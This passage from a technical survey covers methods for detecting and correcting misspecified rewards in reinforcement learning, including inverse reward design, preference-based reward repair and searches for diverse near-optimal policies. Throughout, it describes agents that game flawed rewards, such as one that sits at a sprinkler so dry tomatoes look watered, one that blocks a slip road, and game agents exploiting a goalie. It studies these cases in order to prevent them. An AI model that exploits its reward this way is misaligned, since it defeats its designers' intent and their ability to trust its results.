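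gain(M) = H(w | answers so far) − E[ H(w | answers so far and the answer for M) ]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. E is the average over the answers the designer might give. After the lawn test with β = 1, the delivery robot assigns a 66% probability that the lawn matters and a 50% probability that flowers do. A perfectly reliable answer would provide 1 bit of information about flowers or 0.93 bits about the lawn, while asking about another property with only pavement would provide none. The robot should therefore ask about a property where the shortest route crosses a flower bed.

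The rule generally favours environments where plausible objectives lead to different behaviour. The workshop version of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2020) mentions a road scene where the robot car can't determine whether to overtake a nearby car.

The 2021 experiments used a simulated car merging into the left lane of a motorway, among two other cars and two traffic cones. With simulated designers, the selection rule led to lower regret than picking scenes at random or by how crowded they were. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each method. There was no true objective this time, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the selection rule led to the fewest violations on average.

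Some of the scenes that experts rated most highly as edge cases broke none of the seven rules. In several, the car only narrowly avoided a collision. A checklist of known faults would have missed these scenes, so the result is encouraging. But each proposal took about four minutes of computing, even with a simple model of the car that allowed fast planning. Running a full reinforcement learning process for every candidate objective would be impractical. The robot is also limited to proposing scenes that its simulator can generate.

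### Where this view meets inspection

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) comes closest to combining the two views. Its program offers the designer a small set of candidate rewards, along with the option to see the behaviour each one produces before choosing. In the paper's example, Alice tunes a flight-booking assistant until it picks a $7 non-stop flight. She never penalises overnight flights because the assistant never chose one. The program then offers her two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but choosing the reward that picks the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. With simulated designers, small sets like this led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions.

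Both views use behaviour to narrow down what the designer wants. Inspection varies the policies under one reward, whereas these methods vary the rewards and the environments. He and Dragan, for example, work out a single best trajectory for each reward in each environment, so the designer would not see a second route that scores almost as well.

The difference matters most for flaws already present in the training environment. Suppose the designer had tested the delivery robot at a property with a flower bed, left out the flower penalty and never watched the robot. Under the same formula with β = 1, and with only the flower-bed and pavement routes available, the probability that flowers matter would fall from 50% to 21%, because the robot would take the oversight as a sign of approval. In the boat race, the lagoon was part of the game the agent trained on, so inverse reward design would have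 helped only if the agent knew that the designers had chosen the score with some other course in mind.

The original formula also demands a lot of foresight from the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suppose that the designer expects the robot to take each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(its return). For the delivery robot's first three routes, which earned 8.1, 8.0 and 7.9, the probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30%. The formula therefore assumes the designer foresaw all three routes and accepted the mixture. A designer couldn't do that after watching one run, but might be able to after inspecting the near-optimal set. Inspection could therefore make the inference more accurate, as well as reveal flaws directly.

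### Uncertainty as a reason for varied behaviour

Inverse reward design responds to uncertainty with one cautious plan. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the rational response can be to behave in several different ways. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards, and score a policy by the best of several attempts:

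score = E[ max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) ) ]

The policy produces n independent outputs, y₁ to yₙ. The average is over these outputs and over rewards R drawn from the distribution.

Suppose two rewards are equally likely, one giving 1 point for answer A and the other 1 point for answer B. A policy that always answers A scores 0.5 on average, and with only one attempt, so does any mixture of A and B. With two attempts, a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability scores 0.75, because at least one attempt matches the reward three times out of four. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even mixture is the only optimum for any number of attempts above one, and that the same holds for any number of equally likely rewards of this kind.

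If the rewards are not equally likely, the best mixture gives the more likely answer more often. With probabilities of 70% for A and 30% for the alternative, the best policy for two attempts gives A 70% of the time. With three attempts it gives A about 60% of the time, because there is more room to cover both possibilities. A policy from ordinary training would give A every time.

Unlike the variety bonus that Ghasemi and colleagues used, this score gives no credit for useless outputs, because an output counts only if it does well under some reward in the distribution. The delivery robot gains nothing by using both sides of the pavement if no plausible objective distinguishes them.

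In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems with eight judges, each of which rewarded answers that matched its own target. Six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, depending on the setup, and the model had no information about which. Their method performed better than ordinary training and cautious methods that used the lowest of the eight rewards or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. It also did better on unseen competition problems when the model had several attempts at each.

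The theory covers tasks with a single decision, such as producing one answer, so it does not directly apply to a robot that acts over many steps. It also requires someone to supply a distribution of rewards, which could be a posterior from inverse reward design. The resulting policies might be a good set to inspect, because each would suit some plausible objective. But varied behaviour is useful only if someone can choose among the attempts afterwards. If a robot delivers a parcel only once and nobody is watching, it would do better to avoid the flowers than to choose at random whether to cross them.

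### When the true objective is not among the candidates

All these methods assume that the true objective belongs to a given family of candidates, but it may not. If the delivery robot has no feature for rooms, no amount of evidence will lead it to infer that bedrooms are off limits. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) counts inverse reward design among the methods with this weakness.

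The danger is that the robot becomes confident in the wrong objective. Mindermann and colleagues ran simulations in which the true objective included interactions between features, while the program considered only weighted sums. The program's uncertainty became low, but regret in test environments stayed high. A robot in this position would have little reason to be cautious or ask for help.

One reply is to widen the family. In the same simulations, a program that allowed for interactions could infer them even though its queries covered only simple weighted sums. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go much further and plan for the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation r with the specified reward. The correlation has to hold only in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. Elsewhere the true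 objective could be anything, so the method penalizes the agent for straying from the reference policy's behavior.

Across tasks that included traffic control, pandemic response and language model training, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that also penalised departures from a reference policy. They also tested a version that considered only rewards that were weighted sums of known features. This version lost its advantage when the true objective used features it lacked, but it identifies the weights under which a policy would do worst. They suggest that designers use these weights to revise the reward.

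A wider family makes the agent more cautious but still may not contain the true reward. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r, and choosing a margin for the near-optimal set poses much the same difficulty.

Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot detect when none of its candidates fits by inferring β along with the objective. The inferred β is high if a person's actions look nearly optimal under some candidate and low if they look random under all of them. When β is low, the robot should learn little from the actions. In one of their examples, a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidates accounts for height above the table, so the inferred β is low and the robot can detect that its candidates don't explain the push.

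Bobu and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and physical corrections, and suggest it could extend to written rewards. It may work less well there, since a single written reward gives the robot little to compare. They acknowledge that a rich family usually contains some explanation for a few inputs, so the misfit may look like ordinary human error until the robot has seen many more.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that there may be no single true objective to find. They describe a robot with two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. The designer has mixed up the switches, so any reward that seems right to the designer makes the robot press the wrong one. They conclude that this rules out inverse reward design, which looks for one reward that fits both the designer's picture of the environment and the real one.

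The example depends on attaching the reward to the switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would work whichever switch led there. But designers often reward a means to an end, and then a mistaken belief about the environment can mislead the robot in this way. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the robot should infer which states the designer expects it to reach or avoid, and ask when it is unsure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also relies on questioning people, but about which of two behaviours they prefer, and uses their answers to correct the specified reward.

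## The case for correcting a reward from preferences

A flaw in the reward does no harm until some policy exploits it, so surveying successful policies may be more work than repairing the reward requires. On a third view, a person only needs to watch what the agent currently does and say whether it is acceptable or whether they prefer some other behaviour. A program then adjusts the reward to fit the answers. The person judges a few well-chosen behaviours and never has to write a penalty.

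### Marking bad stretches of behaviour

Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, present an early version called ITERS. It is meant for a user who can recognise bad behaviour but doesn't know the right reward. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent trains for a fixed number of steps, such as 10,000.
2. The program shows the user the ten trajectories that score highest under the current reward.
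3. The user marks the start and end of any bad stretch and explains what was wrong with it.
4. The program generates 10,000 variations of each marked stretch.
5. A neural network learns to predict how many times the user has marked a given kind of stretch.

The explanation can refer to a feature of the state or to the agent's actions, or it can be a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week". The program preserves whatever the explanation mentions and randomises the rest. If the delivery robot's user marks four steps on the flower bed and points to the flowers, the variations keep the flowers but change the robot's position and actions. The network can then learn that the problem was the flowers rather than that corner of the garden.

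In the next round, the network's prediction becomes a *shaping term*, an addition to the reward that steers learning:

new reward = specified reward − λ × predicted marks for the last few steps

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the behaviour returns, the user marks it again and the penalty grows.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, using a program to simulate the user. In a small grid world, the agent lost 1 point for stepping forward and none for turning, so it turned on the spot and never reached its goal. The reward for a driving task had no penalty for changing lanes, and the reward for a stock-control task left out the cost of deliveries. With the best λ for each task, the agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward in the grid world and stock control, and changed lanes about as rarely in driving. This took an average of 3 marks in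 the grid world, 4.34 in stock control and 123.33 in driving, where the unwanted behaviour could take many more forms.

The best λ was 0.1 in the grid world, 0.5 in stock control and 2 in driving. A weak penalty left the flaw in place. In the grid world, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, perhaps because it also discouraged good moves. The researchers could compare the results with a true reward, which a designer working on a real task would not have.

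The ten trajectories come from one partly trained policy, so they may be versions of the same behaviour. A mark also shows the program what to avoid but not what would be better.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a second behaviour for comparison. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with the specified reward and a *reference policy*, which might be a set of hand-written rules, an older system or an imitation of a few demonstrations. The repaired reward has the form

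repaired reward = specified reward + g

The correction g is a neural network that assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, and its output starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, then runs this policy and the reference policy k times each. A person compares every trajectory from one with every trajectory from the other, which makes k² comparisons. The program then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

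It assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people usually prefer the better trajectory but make more mistakes when the two are close:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

R is the return under the true reward. Suppose the delivery robot's true reward includes both earlier penalties, and the reference policy stays on the pavement but takes a 27-step detour, with a return of 7.3. The flower-bed route has a return of 6.1, so the person would prefer the detour about 77% of the time.

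People compare whole trajectories, which makes it harder to work out which steps led them to judge a trajectory badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept this difficulty because earlier research found that people's judgements of short clips do not match the sum of the rewards in each clip.

### Lowering the reward only where it was too high

When the person prefers the detour to the flower bed, g could fit the answer in two ways, by lowering the reward for the flower-bed route or by raising the reward for the detour. PBRR favours lowering. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the rewards people write are usually either right or too generous, and that this covers most of the cases Krakovna and colleagues collected. The network therefore learns by minimising

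loss = preference loss + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

The preference loss is low when the repaired reward predicts the person's answers. L⁺ covers pairs that the specified reward ranked correctly and penalises any correction to the return of either trajectory. L⁻ covers pairs that the specified reward ranked wrongly and penalises corrections only to the return of the trajectory the person preferred. Neither term penalises corrections to the rejected trajectory in a wrongly ranked pair, so most of the correction falls there.

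Both weights equal 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs. They shrink as that number grows, so g can later raise rewards where the specified reward was too low.

For the delivery robot, the first round compares the flower-bed route with the detour, and the correction lowers the flower-bed route's reward below 7.3. The robot then tries the bedroom, which still earns 8.0, and the second round lowers that reward too. In the third round, the robot takes the ordinary pavement route, which earns 7.9. The person prefers this route to the detour and the specified reward also ranks it higher, so no more correction is needed, and the robot ends up doing better than the reference policy.

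If g had instead raised the detour's return above 8.1, the robot would have copied the detour and never tried the shorter pavement route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this kind of copying in a grid world where the agent should water all the tomatoes. When they removed L⁺ and L⁻, the agent learned to visit only the three tomatoes that the reference policy visited.

The delivery example needs two corrections, the same number as trial and error. The person doesn't have to write the penalties, but still discovers the bedroom problem only after the flower bed problem, when inspection could have shown both at once.

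### Results on four benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments where the specified reward was known to cause reward hacking.

| Environment | Behaviour under the specified reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic response | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | Imitates real governments' measures | 6,241 |
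| Insulin dosing | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Blocks a slip road so that motorway traffic stays fast | Imitates a few runs of a driver model | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

After two updates to the reward, PBRR beat every baseline in all the environments except traffic, where it matched a method that learns a reward from preferences alone. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. The first results came from three seeds. With nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round in every environment except traffic, and no baseline was significantly better than PBRR after the comparisons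 began.

Two of the baselines failed in ways that help explain these results. In the tomato environment, one baseline learned a reward from preferences alone. The preferred trajectories always had more visits to tomatoes, so it rewarded every visit, although only the first visit to each tomato counts, and the agent stayed beside one tomato. The other, residual reward modelling, also learns a correction to the specified reward, but it compares the current policy's trajectories with one another. All of these trajectories headed for the sprinkler, and the preferred ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction therefore raised the reward along that path, and the agent never explored the top half of the grid.

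When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew half of PBRR's comparisons from within the current policy, early results were worse in the tomato and pandemic environments, and later results declined in insulin dosing. Although the mixture eventually did better in the pandemic environment, this is good evidence that comparisons between different policies can reveal what comparisons within one policy miss.

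Other baselines penalised the agent for straying from the reference policy. They also did no better than PBRR, even though the researchers tuned the penalty using the true reward. A mediocre reference policy limits an agent that has to stay close to it, whereas PBRR uses the reference only for comparison.

All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need about 17 hours for one round in the pandemic environment, although the 6,241 pairs involve only 158 trajectories and ranking those might be quicker. In the tomato environment, PBRR performed worse when the researchers made the program's answers noisier, so that its accuracy on a pair it would have judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%.

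PBRR also needs a specified reward that contains some information about the task. When it started from a random reward in the tomato environment, it did not reach near-optimal performance. It did repair rewards that were too harsh, though this took more comparisons in the tomato environment.

### Training again on the repaired reward

A corrected reward might work only for the policies trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study cases where a reward learned from preferences cannot train a new policy from scratch. To check for this problem, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies with new seeds on PBRR's repaired rewards. The new policies reached near-optimal performance in the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments.

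They also trained for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments, but it eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing. The extra training probably exposed a mismatch that the comparisons had missed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training a new policy for only as long as during the repair, which avoids the problem but leaves the flaw in the reward. The flaw would be difficult to find by reading the reward, because g is a neural network rather than a named penalty.

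### What a single reference policy can miss

PBRR can stop at a bad policy if the reference policy is worse. Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes a 25-step route through the neighbour's greenhouse. This route earns 7.5, and the customer minds it even more than trampled flowers. The customer prefers the flower-bed route, which also earns more under the specified reward. L⁺ then discourages any change to the reward, so the robot keeps trampling the flowers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which PBRR improves on the reference policy but never finds the best one.

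They do prove that PBRR's final policy is at least as good as the reference policy once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next. The proof assumes that:

- training finds an optimal policy for the repaired reward;
- the person compares every trajectory that either policy could produce;
- the person makes no mistakes, and judges each trajectory by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones;
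- the repaired reward agrees with every answer.

The final policy's actions are optimal under the repaired reward, so this reward ranks each of the policy's trajectories at least as high as any trajectory from the reference policy. Since the repaired reward agrees with a person who is always right, the same ranking holds for the intended task.

The guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy. It holds in the greenhouse example because trampling flowers is better than going through the greenhouse.

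Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues address this with a variant that sometimes drops the reference policy. It tracks every policy that could still be best given the person's answers so far, and finds the two that differ most in ways those answers have not settled. If the current and reference policies differ much less than those two, the person compares those two instead. This comes close to inspection, since the program looks for different policies that might all be right.

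For this variant, they prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that returns are weighted sums of known features. In three random environments with 729 policies each, regret grew more slowly than √T, though with a narrower margin of uncertainty than the proof requires. Tracking every possible policy is intractable in larger environments, so the four benchmark experiments always used the reference policy, and the regret bound does not cover them.

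A reference policy could also lead people to reject a good solution because it looks strange. Suppose the robot discovers a harmless 15-step route through a side gate, but a customer who is used to the front path prefers the slow detour. PBRR would treat the new route as overrated and lower its reward. The benchmark results do not show how often this would happen, because the simulated person knew the true reward and tended to favour good trajectories however odd they looked.

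Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the realistic ones. They think a reference policy is useful if it visits states and actions that the current policy does not, even if it performs badly. But a random policy can correct the agent only when the person prefers its behaviour to the agent's. A person might plausibly prefer random behaviour to that of an agent standing at a sprinkler, but is much less likely to prefer it to that of a delivery robot that tramples a few flowers and still delivers the parcel.

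### Judging behaviour that no agent has produced

ITERS and PBRR train a policy in every round, which can be slow in a simulator and dangerous with a real robot. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) avoids this by collecting preferences between imagined outcomes. Its method, EARS, creates a new reward instead of repairing an existing one.

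Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and write a short list of measurable features. They also estimate the range of totals each feature could reach in an episode. The program then draws random totals from those ranges to form pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. From many candidate pairs, the program picks the one where the preferred outcome varies most across the rewards that remain plausible.

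For the delivery robot, the first question might be whether a route of 19 steps, 4 of them on flowers, is better than one of 25 steps with none on flowers. If the penalty for each step is 0.1 and the person chooses the longer route, the extra penalty for a step on flowers must be above 0.15. If the person then prefers the flower-bed route to one of 39 steps, the extra penalty must be below 0.5. Two reliable answers have narrowed it to a fairly small range before anyone has trained a robot. The designer can also read the result, because the reward is a weighted sum of named features.

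The experiments covered pandemic response, insulin dosing and traffic, with two true rewards for each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues scored each learned reward with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is 1 when two rewards rank a set of trajectories identically and −1 when the rankings are reversed. After 2,000 noisy simulated answers, EARS scored 0.74 on the first insulin reward and 0.71 on the second. A language model that wrote a reward directly from a very detailed description did much worse on the first, scoring 0.21, and slightly better on the second, scoring 0.84.

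These scores probably overstate how well EARS works. The researchers fitted the model behind its simulated person to the same 500 trajectories on which they tested the learned reward. A second set of experiments avoids this problem by having a language model answer from a written description of the goals. With a description that a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 and 0.89 on the insulin rewards, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 for writing the reward directly. It did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic rewards.

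Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train policies on the learned rewards, because training in these environments takes a lot of computation. The test trajectories came from agents that were learning the true reward, so they may include few of the exploits an agent would find when training on the learned reward. The study also had no human participants, and the researchers leave open whether people can reason about imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

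### Finding a flaw that every successful policy shares

In the earlier delivery example, the robot dropped the parcel hard on every route, so comparing the routes could not reveal the problem. PBRR might reveal it, because its reference policy can come from outside the near-optimal set. If the reference policy comes from an older robot that puts parcels down gently, a person comparing the two has a reason to notice the drop, but a reference policy that also drops the parcel would not help.

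With ITERS, the user can mark the drop without a comparison if they notice it and the state includes information about the landing. EARS can prompt the user about landings before a parcel has broken, but only if the language models included landing force as a feature.

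## Does repeated training show the range of successful behaviours?

The easiest way to produce several successful policies for a designer to inspect is to run the same training program again with new seeds. This takes no new code, and nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as a different behaviour. But if every run ends in the same behaviour, the designer can't tell whether the reward allows only that behaviour or the training method keeps finding it first.

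Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, tried this at the games company Electronic Arts on a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. Human testers search the game for exploits, which here are weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie that make scoring too easy, and they have to search again whenever developers change the game. Fuchs and colleagues trained an agent to do this instead. The agent controls one forward against the goalie, using the same buttons and sticks as a human player, and acts only on every fifth frame so that it can't rely on superhuman reactions. It earns reward for goals, for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots with a good chance of scoring.

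Twenty agents were trained with different seeds, and each run took between 16 and 152 minutes. Nine agents learned to score with a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other 11 learned to score with a backhand shot from the right.

Twenty runs are too few to rule out rarer strategies. If training reached some third strategy in 5% of runs, there would be a 36% chance of never seeing it in 20. A designer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. More runs may not help at all if two strategies clearly earn more reward than the others, because a good training method will keep producing those two.

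### Withholding reward for strategies already found

Fuchs and colleagues' method, RAID, makes a small change to ordinary training:

1. Train an agent until it scores on 90% of its attempts or has stopped improving for 50,000 steps.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals, and record its average shot position and most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts.
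4. Train a new agent from scratch, giving no reward for strategies similar to any on the list.

Based on the developers' feedback, two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within 2 metres of each other. A backhand and a snapshot from the same spot count as different, as do two backhands taken 3 metres apart.

The researchers ran RAID twice with different seeds, once for 10 rounds (14 hours) and once for 30 rounds (48 hours). Rounds averaged about an hour and a half, within the range of the ordinary runs. In its first ten rounds, each experiment found both patterns from the repeated runs and eight more. New strategies then became harder to find. In the longer experiment, 19 of the 30 rounds passed the 10% threshold, but only 3 of the last 11 did.

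The developers found that six of the strategies from the first experiment matched exploits that human testers had already discovered in sessions lasting hours. The exploits were still in the game because the experiment used an outdated version. The flaw was in the goalie rather than the reward, but the search problem is the same because the agent scores in ways the designers would not accept. The match is good evidence that repeated training can miss behaviours that matter to them. It does not give a detection rate because the paper does not report how many known exploits RAID missed.

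The similarity rule also has gaps. One agent learned to shoot from two different places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around its average position, so later agents could still earn reward for shooting from there. If an agent divided its shots evenly between two places more than 4 metres apart, the circle might contain neither, and the next agent could learn the same behaviour. Some agents also scored without shooting, which the researchers had not expected and their program initially failed to record.

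RAID doesn't distinguish an exploit from a legitimate way to score, so a person still has to review the list.

### Blaming the reward after one run

The two RAID experiments found mostly similar strategies, but each found at least one that the other missed. So if a developer adjusts the goalie and an exploit doesn't appear in the next experiment, that could be chance. Running the old agent against the new goalie is also inconclusive, because the agent has learned to play against one exact version of the game, and a slight change can make it fail even if the exploit still works. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that testers have to imitate the strategy by hand to check a fix.

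Reward repair has the same difficulty, and a recent language model experiment shows how much runs can differ. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide whether to speak or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. The model writes out its reasoning before it decides. One reward gives 1 point for a correct decision. The other gives 1.3 points if the decision is correct and also depends on the reasoning, so that the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short.

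Mendi and Bent trained three models on each reward, using a different seed for each. They then measured how much the content of the reasoning mattered. In one test they removed the second half of the reasoning, and in another they put neutral filler in its place. Before training, the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and removing the second half changed 27.7%, a gap of 12.6 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the remaining half of the reasoning was influencing the decision. The table gives the gap after training, in percentage points.

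| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decisions that depend on reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

Runs with the simpler reward differ by up to 18 points, while the averages for the two rewards differ by less than 6. If a researcher had trained only one model on each reward, six of the nine possible pairs would have favoured the more elaborate reward, two would have favoured the simpler one, and one would have been a tie. Testing those two models on more conversations would not have helped, because the gap in every run was already statistically significant. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, rather than the test question, as the unit of evidence when they compare rewards.

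A single run can show that a reward permits a bad behaviour, because the policy exists and the designer can measure its return. It can't show that the reward makes the behaviour likely, or that a revised reward has removed it. Suppose a bad behaviour appears in two of five runs, and the designer then revises the reward in a way that doesn't affect it. If the true rate is 40%, the next run has a 60% chance of not showing the behaviour, but the chance that five runs all avoid it is only about 8%. Repeated training is therefore useful for measuring how often a behaviour occurs, even when it is a poor way to discover new ones.

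### Training one new policy after another

RAID removes the reward for a whole region of behaviour. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, also train policies in turn, but their method, RSPO, checks each trajectory separately. It calculates how unlikely the agent's actions would have been under an earlier policy πⱼ:

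novelty = −Σ log πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum is over the steps of the trajectory, and πⱼ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the earlier policy would have taken the same action in the same state. If that probability is 90% at each of ten steps, the novelty is about 1, and if it is 10% at each step, the novelty is about 23. If a trajectory's novelty exceeds a threshold for every earlier policy, the agent receives the ordinary reward. Otherwise, it receives only a bonus for actions that the earlier policies would rarely take. Once the agent behaves differently enough, it trains on the specified reward alone, so it can reach a local optimum of that reward instead of a compromise between reward and novelty.

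One test was the game Monster-Hunt, in which two agents move around a grid. An agent gets 2 points for an apple. If both agents reach the monster together, each gets 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. In 20 runs of ordinary training with restarts, the agents only learned to eat apples. In 20 rounds of RSPO, they also learned to wait together in a corner or at an edge until the monster came. They learned the best strategy too, which is to chase the monster together. To find this strategy, RSPO needed a second bonus for reaching situations where a model trained on earlier policies predicted the reward badly.

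The restarts therefore missed the best policy as well as the variety of successful behaviours. Defining a near-optimal set relative to the best of those runs would have set the threshold for inclusion too low.

Fu, Du and colleagues, in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, object to comparing policies by their actions. In a football simulation, a player far from the ball can take random actions without affecting the game. A measure based on actions would count this as a new strategy, even though the attack looks the same. Their method, SIPO, compares the states that policies reach, such as the positions of the players and the ball, and accounts for how far apart those states are.

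The football experiments counted the different passing routes in sets of four policies. With three attackers against one defender, SIPO found 3.0 routes on average, while retraining with new seeds found 2.7. Each figure is an average of three trials, so this difference means little, and Fu and colleagues call retraining "a strong baseline" for small sets. In two harder scenarios with full teams, retraining found 1.7 and 2.0 routes, while SIPO found about 3 in each. The method Masood and Doshi-Velez used for treatment policies found 2.7, 2.3 and 1.7 routes in the three scenarios, so a bonus for variety does not guarantee more variety than new seeds.

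When Fu and colleagues asked for ten policies with three attackers, one version of SIPO found 5.7 routes and the best earlier method found 3.7. SIPO was also the only method to discover the "one-two", in which a player passes to a teammate and receives the ball back behind the defender, and it did so in every trial.

### Training several policies together

Policies trained in turn can't adjust to those that come later, so the first may leave little room for the rest. Fu and colleagues prove that halving the required distance between policies is enough to make up for this. Suppose the best jointly trained set has M policies, each at least a distance δ from the others. If M policies are trained in turn, and each must be at least δ/2 from the earlier ones, their total return will be at least as high as that of the jointly trained set.

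A policy cannot be closer than δ/2 to two members of the joint set, since those two would then be closer than δ to each other. Each policy therefore rules out at most one member. When the program trains its third policy, for example, the first two have ruled out at most two members, so at least one of the three best is still available and the third policy can do at least as well as the third-best member. The proof assumes that training finds the best permitted policy every time.

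Training the policies one at a time was also easier in practice. In a simple navigation task with four landmarks, it produced policies for 3.5 landmarks on average, compared with 2.0 for joint training. But it can take longer, because each run can start only after the previous one finishes.

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* trains the whole set together and puts a floor under every policy's return:

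maximise ½ Σᵢ minⱼ ‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖², subject to J(πᵢ) ≥ α J(best) for every i

Here ψᵢ is the average of policy i's features, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and minⱼ selects the policy most similar to it. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, two tight groups of near-copies score badly however far apart the groups are. The program trains one policy on the specified reward alone and uses its return as J(best). For each of the other policies, it gives the specified reward more weight when the policy's return is below the floor and less when it is above.

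With α at 0.9, DOMiNO found ten policies for a two-legged simulated body whose task was to stand. Some stood on both legs, others stood on one with the free leg lifted forwards or backwards, and one stamped. All ten earned a high return, so the reward for standing barely restricts how the body stands. When the researchers replaced the minimum return with a fixed weighting of reward and variety, small changes in the weights switched the results from varied but poor policies to good policies with no variety. Fuchs and colleagues nevertheless chose a simpler method for their game testers, citing earlier evidence that DOMiNO can be unstable and fail to find diverse behaviours in complex environments.

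Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, use no floor during training. Their method, RePPO, starts from a score for the whole population:

score = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) × exp(−dᵢⱼ² / ℓ²)

The first sum adds up the policies' returns. The second adds up a penalty for every pair of policies, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their behaviours and ℓ sets how far apart they must be before the penalty fades. Two identical policies with returns of 100 each score 100 + 100 − 100, so the copy adds nothing. Two policies with the same returns but a distance ℓ apart score about 163.

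Under this score, each of four identical policies could raise the total by earning less reward, because its overlap with the others would then subtract less from it. Hedayatian and colleagues found that this made training unstable. RePPO therefore always gives the specified reward its full weight and adds a limited push away from similar policies.

Experiments on simulated walking tasks compared RePPO with policies trained independently on different seeds. They described behaviour by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground and measured variety with the Vendi Score, which can be read as the effective number of different behaviours in a set. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, 32 independent policies scored 1.04, so they were practically all the same, while RePPO's policies scored 6.02.

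In Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine, all 40 independently trained policies (eight in each of five trials) patrolled near the sea floor. In four of the trials, RePPO's best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. Repeated training had missed a better strategy, as it had in Monster-Hunt.

### Dividing the environment into corridors

For navigation tasks, a program can try different routes directly instead of relying on training to find them. In *What are my options?*, Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) divide a grid into square cells and link neighbouring cells into corridors. Two policies count as different if they follow different corridors.

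The program trains a separate policy for each corridor. During training, if the agent leaves through the side, the attempt ends with no further reward. If it reaches the far end, it receives the best possible return from there. When the designer later uses the policy, an agent that leaves the corridor switches to the ordinary optimal policy instead of stopping. Because rewards in this method are never negative, continuing can't reduce the return. The complete policy therefore earns at least the return from corridor training, and the program keeps only policies for which this minimum is close enough to the optimum.

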